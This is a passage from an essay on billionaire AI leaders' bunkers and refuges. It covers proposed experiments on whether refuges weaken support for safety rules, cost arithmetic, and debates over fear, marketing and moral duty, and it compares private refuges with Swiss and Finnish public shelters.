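Even a perfect match between having a refuge or exit plan and opposing safety rules would prove little among these five people. Three of them (Altman, Thiel and Zuckerberg) have documented refuges or exit plans. If exactly three of the five opposed safety rules, and refuges had no effect, there would still be a one in ten chance that the opponents were those same three.

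A larger sample would help only if the effect were large. If 30% of leaders without refuges opposed safety rules and refuges raised that to 60%, researchers would need about 42 leaders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If refuges raised it only to 35%, they would need almost 1,400 in each group, which is far more than the number of people who run leading AI companies.

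Fear also makes it harder to compare leaders who own refuges with those who don't. A frightened executive is more likely both to buy a refuge and to want safety rules. Owners might therefore look more careful than other leaders even if their refuges had made them slightly less careful.

### An experiment with random refuges

Researchers could separate the effect of refuges from the effect of fear by assigning refuges at random in a game. For example, they could recruit 1,000 managers to play the heads of rival AI companies. In each round, each player would decide how long to test a model before releasing it. Longer testing would cost money but lower the chance of a disaster that wipes out everybody's earnings.

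The researchers would divide the players into four groups of 250. One group would have no refuge, and another would have one that saves 60% of a player's earnings in a disaster. The other two groups would have a refuge that saves only 2%, but one would see that figure and the other would see only a flattering brochure. The refuges would be free, so players wouldn't have to choose between paying for a refuge and paying for safety. If players who saw the brochure released their models sooner than players who saw the 2% figure, the cause would be false confidence.

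The experiment should also randomly vary the number of rivals and the chance of disaster. That would show whether a refuge matters more or less than competition or optimism. With 250 players in each group, researchers would probably detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. But managers in a game might be more cautious than executives with billions of dollars at stake, or less cautious because nobody can die.

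Researchers could check the result against real planning decisions, which depend partly on luck. Planning authorities approve some refuges and refuse others on narrow grounds, such as how visible a roof is from a footpath. Executives on either side of a close decision were probably about equally frightened when they applied. Researchers could then compare how long the two groups' companies tested new models before and after the ruling, and what laws they lobbied for. There would be few such cases, and refused applicants often have other refuges, as Thiel did when he lost his appeal over the lodge.

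## What do the bunkers prove in the argument over who bears AI risk?

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI cite billionaires' bunkers as evidence. They draw four conclusions:

- AI insiders know that a disaster is coming.
- Talk of doom is marketing, and the bunkers are part of the show.
- The rich expect to escape the damage they cause.
- The rich worry about extinction because it is the one harm that money cannot avert.

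A bunker on its own is weak evidence for any of these, because it costs a billionaire so little.

### What a cheap hedge reveals

An owner worth $100 billion who spends $50 million on a refuge has spent 0.05% of their fortune. For a household with $200,000, the same fraction would be $100, enough for a torch, some tinned food and a few cases of bottled water. Nobody would conclude from that purchase that the household expected civilisation to end.

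The purchase is worth its price if the chance of catastrophe is at least

p = c / (s × m)

where c is the fraction of the fortune spent, s is the shielded share, and m is what the owner stands to lose, counted in fortunes. If the refuge would save half of a loss equal to the whole fortune, p is 0.1%. An owner who values his life and family at ten times his fortune would buy at 0.01%. A refuge bought only against a hostile AI, with a shielded share of 2%, needs a higher chance, 2.5% if m is 1 and 0.25% if m is 10.

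These figures are minimums. Someone who thought disaster had a 50% chance would buy the same refuge, so we can't tell from the purchase whether an owner's estimate is at the minimum or far above it. When Evan Osnos asked Justin Kan, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, what his prepping friends had in common, Kan answered, "Lots of money and resources" (reprinted in Isegoria's *A Remote Event, but One with a Very Severe Downside*, 2017).

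Much heavier spending would reveal more. Douglas Rushkoff told KCRW that the super-rich are putting roughly 20% of their assets into a "Plan B". For the owner above, that would be $20 billion. If the refuge would save half of his fortune, spending that much makes sense only if he has at least a 40% chance of needing it. But the known costs are far lower. Mark Zuckerberg's Kauai estate, mansions included, has cost about 0.15% of his fortune of more than $200 billion. Elon Musk might reach 20% if his stake in SpaceX counts as a Plan B, though SpaceX also makes money launching satellites.

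### Do insiders know something?

Skinner (2025), a finance and technology blogger, points out that the bunker builders created Facebook, PayPal, LinkedIn and OpenAI, understand technology better than almost anyone, and seem deeply afraid. The American Conservative's *Benedict Option For Skrillionaires* calls the ultra-rich "canaries in the civilizational coal mine".

Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, Zuckerberg started buying land on Kauai in 2014, and Sam Altman described his supplies in 2016, so none of them could have been reacting to test results from today's models. Some of the fears also have ordinary origins. According to *La survie des plus riches* (2017), a French translation of Osnos's article, Steve Huffman had worried since he saw *Deep Impact*, a 1998 film about a comet. One scene, shot near his old school, shows people trapped in traffic as they flee, and it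 convinced him he needed a motorcycle. In the same article, the investor Roy Bahat says that technology companies reward people who can imagine radically different futures, and that people who follow such thoughts to their conclusion often arrive at a utopia or a dystopia.

Pearls and Irritations' *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can’t predict the next global catastrophe* argues that elite fear mostly reflects anxiety, since vivid disasters feel more likely than they are and rich people have more to lose. This is a plausible psychological explanation, but it doesn't show that the fears are wrong, because an anxious person who runs an AI company can still have seen something alarming.

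Owning a refuge is only weak evidence that an executive has seen something alarming. For a rough calculation, suppose half of the executives who have seen nothing alarming own a refuge, in line with Reid Hoffman's guess about Silicon Valley's billionaires, and three-quarters of those who have seen something alarming own one. If you thought there was a 10% chance that a particular executive had seen something alarming, learning that he owns a refuge should raise your estimate to about 14%.

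Executives' public statements are better evidence than a bunker of whether insiders are worried. Dario Amodei, for example, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, which is far above the minimum that would justify a $50 million shelter. A sudden change in behavior would also be better evidence. If the heads of several AI companies moved their families abroad in the same month, it would be reasonable to ask what they had seen.

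### Are the bunkers part of the marketing?

*The doomsday mirage* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Observer, suggests that Silicon Valley's hopes for profit depend on people thinking AI's potential is immeasurable. Warnings that AI could end the world also make it sound worth investing in. This suspicion is common enough that Knuchel (2026), in *Warum verbreiten Tech-CEOs die KI-Weltuntergangsszenarien?*, set out six theories about why technology executives spread doomsday scenarios.

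Some of the talk may well serve a commercial purpose. Altman's support for government licensing, for example, had faded by the time OpenAI had more rivals. But advertising needs an audience, and most refuge owners avoid publicity, as Zuckerberg's nondisclosure agreements and Thiel's long-unnoticed citizenship show. One hedge-fund manager refused to talk to Osnos because "anonymity is priceless".

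Altman is the exception, since he told a reporter about his guns and gas masks. OpenAI was then a new non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell. He later said that no shelter would help if AGI went wrong, which does little to promote bunkers. The businesses that clearly profit from billionaires' bunkers are shelter companies, whose owners mention Zuckerberg to journalists.

Someone can also believe a warning and profit from it, as a doctor who sells vaccines does. Evidence that warnings of AI catastrophe raise a company's share price would not prove that the danger is invented.

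### Escaping the damage, or fearing the one thing money can't stop

Rushkoff's "insulation equation" is one version of the charge that the rich expect to escape the damage they cause. In *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse* (The Guardian, 2018), he writes that technology investors came to see the future as a fixed scenario to bet on rather than something people create. In his view, this freed them from thinking about the moral effects of their work.

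Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor make a broader political charge in *The rise of end times fascism* (2025), where they describe the ideology of the far right as "a monstrous, supremacist survivalism" and include the movement for corporate city states where wealthy people could escape taxes. Klein told Democracy Now! that the fascists of the 1930s at least promised a utopia, whereas today's elites are betting against the future and "fueling the fires". According to the publisher's description of their book, *End Times Fascism* (2026), these groups welcome collapse because they expect to be "among the saved".

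Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, gives this view some support from the inside. He told Osnos that he disliked his acquaintances' survival plans because his peers seemed to feel they were giants who would be spared even if the failure was their own.

But a bunker is a poor example of a bet against the future. Someone who bets against a company makes money when it fails, whereas a refuge owner would lose almost everything in a collapse, just a little less than his neighbours. The 99.95% of his fortune that he didn't spend on the refuge depends on the world carrying on. Many refuges also guard against things their owners did not cause. Fresh Air reports that Kan told Osnos about a hedge-fund friend who wanted a home abroad in case Donald Trump became a dictator. Klein and Taylor's stronger evidence is what people say and fund in politics, which would matter just as much if none of them owned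 a shelter.

The rich don't always expect to escape, either. Robert Dugger, a former hedge-fund partner, remembered a New York dinner in the early 2000s at which multimillionaires and a few billionaires discussed flying their families to ranches or foreign houses. One guest asked whether they would also take the pilot's family and the mechanics, and how many of their servants they would bring. By the end, most of them agreed that they couldn't simply run.

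In the 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, the researcher Kate Crawford argued that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from harms AI was already doing, such as discrimination at work and in the courts. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the people voicing this worry most loudly were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificially intelligent "apex predator".

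Arithmetic supports part of her argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance of mass unemployment, in which an ordinary person would lose half of what he has, and a 2% chance of a hostile AI, in which he would lose everything. His expected losses are 10% and 2%, so unemployment is the bigger worry by a factor of five. If he is rich enough to avoid 95% of the harm from unemployment, that expected loss falls to 0.5%, and the hostile AI is the bigger worry by a factor of four. Rich and poor people who agree on every probability could therefore still campaign about different dangers.

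This explains who worries about extinction, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. One reason not to call the fear a luxury is that a hostile AI that killed billionaires in their bunkers would kill everyone else too. The worry has also spread well beyond rich men since 2016. Hundreds of academics signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Rushkoff's and Crawford's explanations conflict if they concern the same catastrophe, because the rich can't expect to escape it and also fear it because their money can't stop it. For some owners, the explanations probably concern different catastrophes. Altman, for example, had an escape plan for a pandemic but expects no shelter to help against a hostile AI. Self-interest gives an owner like this good reason to fund research on controlling AI, but much less reason to fund unemployment benefits. Billionaires' donations and lobbying might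 show this pattern, but the evidence so far is mixed. Billionaires spent heavily to defeat California's wealth tax, but some AI leaders have proposed sharing AI's profits.

### Is prepping a moral miscalculation?

Levchin regarded preparing for survival as "a moral miscalculation", according to *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017), a forum discussion that quotes Osnos. He thought the income gap was the real danger and the other fears were artificial. He also thought people should invest in solutions while the economy was still fairly healthy. Klein and Taylor put it more strongly, writing that to "bank on your bunker" is to betray our duties to one another.

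Defenders call a refuge ordinary insurance that harms nobody. Governments encourage the same habit on a small scale. Switzerland advises everyone to keep a week's food and nine litres of water. A household that can look after itself also leaves more help for others. Huffman liked the principle of "radical self-reliance", which he learned at the Burning Man festival and took to mean being happy to help others but not wanting to depend on them.

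Money alone doesn't settle the dispute, because someone worth $100 billion can pay for both a bunker and many homeless shelters. Dugger said that many of his wealthy acquaintances gave to good causes, because they knew the only real answer was to fix the problem, but also invested in escape. Levchin's question about donations is a fair test of such people, and an owner who has given generously passes it. But the comparison with insurance is imperfect, because fire insurance premiums also pay for other people's losses and spending on a bunker doesn't.

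The clearest way a refuge can harm others is through its use of land. Zuckerberg's 2,300 acres are about 0.65% of Kauai, and in December 2016 companies he controlled filed lawsuits over small plots inside the estate in which Hawaiian families had inherited shares. The suits could have forced sales, but he dropped them the next month after protests. The harm came from the size of the estate rather than from the shelter, since a holiday home on the same land could have caused the same dispute.

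A bunker's effect on its neighbours' water supply depends on what the owner grows. Few neighbours would notice the water 20 people use for drinking, cooking and washing, but irrigating enough land to feed them could take more than 8,000 cubic metres a year in a dry region and might lower the water level in nearby wells.

Buying rice or antibiotics years in advance gives producers time to make more, but buying them in the first week of a shortage takes them from someone else.

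The most serious harm bunkers might do is to weaken political support for prevention, though the evidence for this comes mainly from games played by students. That could hurt millions of people, and a bunker's owner might not notice that his own support had weakened. An owner who wants to defend his bunker as harmless should therefore keep paying for prevention after building it.

### Shelter for everyone

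Switzerland has spent 60 years providing shelters for its whole population, while American billionaires buy bunkers for themselves. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* counts around 370,000 private and public shelters, with places in principle for every resident. Some areas fall short. Geneva has places for 76% of its people, while Canton Bern has places for 107%, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*.

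Finland has about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million people, roughly 85% of the population, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Preparedness in their blood*. Finnish law requires a shelter in any building with more than 1,200 square metres of floor space. An underground swimming pool in Helsinki can become a shelter for almost 4,000 people within hours.

These places are cheap because they are basic. The law guarantees each occupant one square metre. A Swiss homeowner who doesn't build a required shelter pays 1,400 francs per place, roughly $1,750. At that price, $50 million would pay for about 28,000 places, while a private refuge might spend it on 20 people.

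Public shelters avoid some of the worst problems of private refuges. Swiss residents don't need a jet to reach their shelter, because they should be able to walk there within 30 minutes, or 60 in the mountains. Staff have little reason to seize a building where their own families already have places. Politicians who take risks with the country's safety have much the same protection as the people who would suffer for it.

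But the Swiss and Finnish shelters are meant for wars and short stays. Swiss plans assume stays of a few hours to a few days, although people could stay for weeks. Switzerland gives owners five days to get a shelter ready, and Finland allows 72 hours. Many Swiss shelters now hold wine, and one holds a pottery kiln. In September 2026, more than 2,000 people tested a shelter under a sports arena in Kuopio, Finland. *Finland ran Europe's largest civil defense drill since World War II* (Zoria, 2026) notes that the shelter had never been used for its wartime purpose.

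| Catastrophe | What a public shelter would do | What the public needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war triggered by AI | Protect many people from blast and fallout | Human control of launch decisions |
| Infrastructure collapse | Give people somewhere to sleep and collect supplies | Reserves of fuel, food and spare parts |
| Mass unemployment with unrest | Very little | Income for people without work |
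| Power seizure | Nothing, since the new rulers would run it | Courts and soldiers who refuse illegal orders |
| Hostile AI | Almost nothing | Safer AI and a way to shut it down |

An engineered pandemic would be worse still, because a crowded shelter would spread the disease.

Finland's supply committees may help more than its shelters if infrastructure collapses. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority describes 27 committees in which officials and companies look for weaknesses in supplies of energy, food, medicine and other essentials. The committees noticed that a chemical used to purify drinking water is normally a by-product of the cellulose industry, so a halt in paper production would also threaten the water supply. Finland now has agreements with other suppliers. A town of 100,000 people needs very roughly 60 kilograms of chlorine a day to disinfect its water. A billionaire who feared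 a long blackout could buy the nearest town a three-month reserve, with storage tanks, for well under $1 million.
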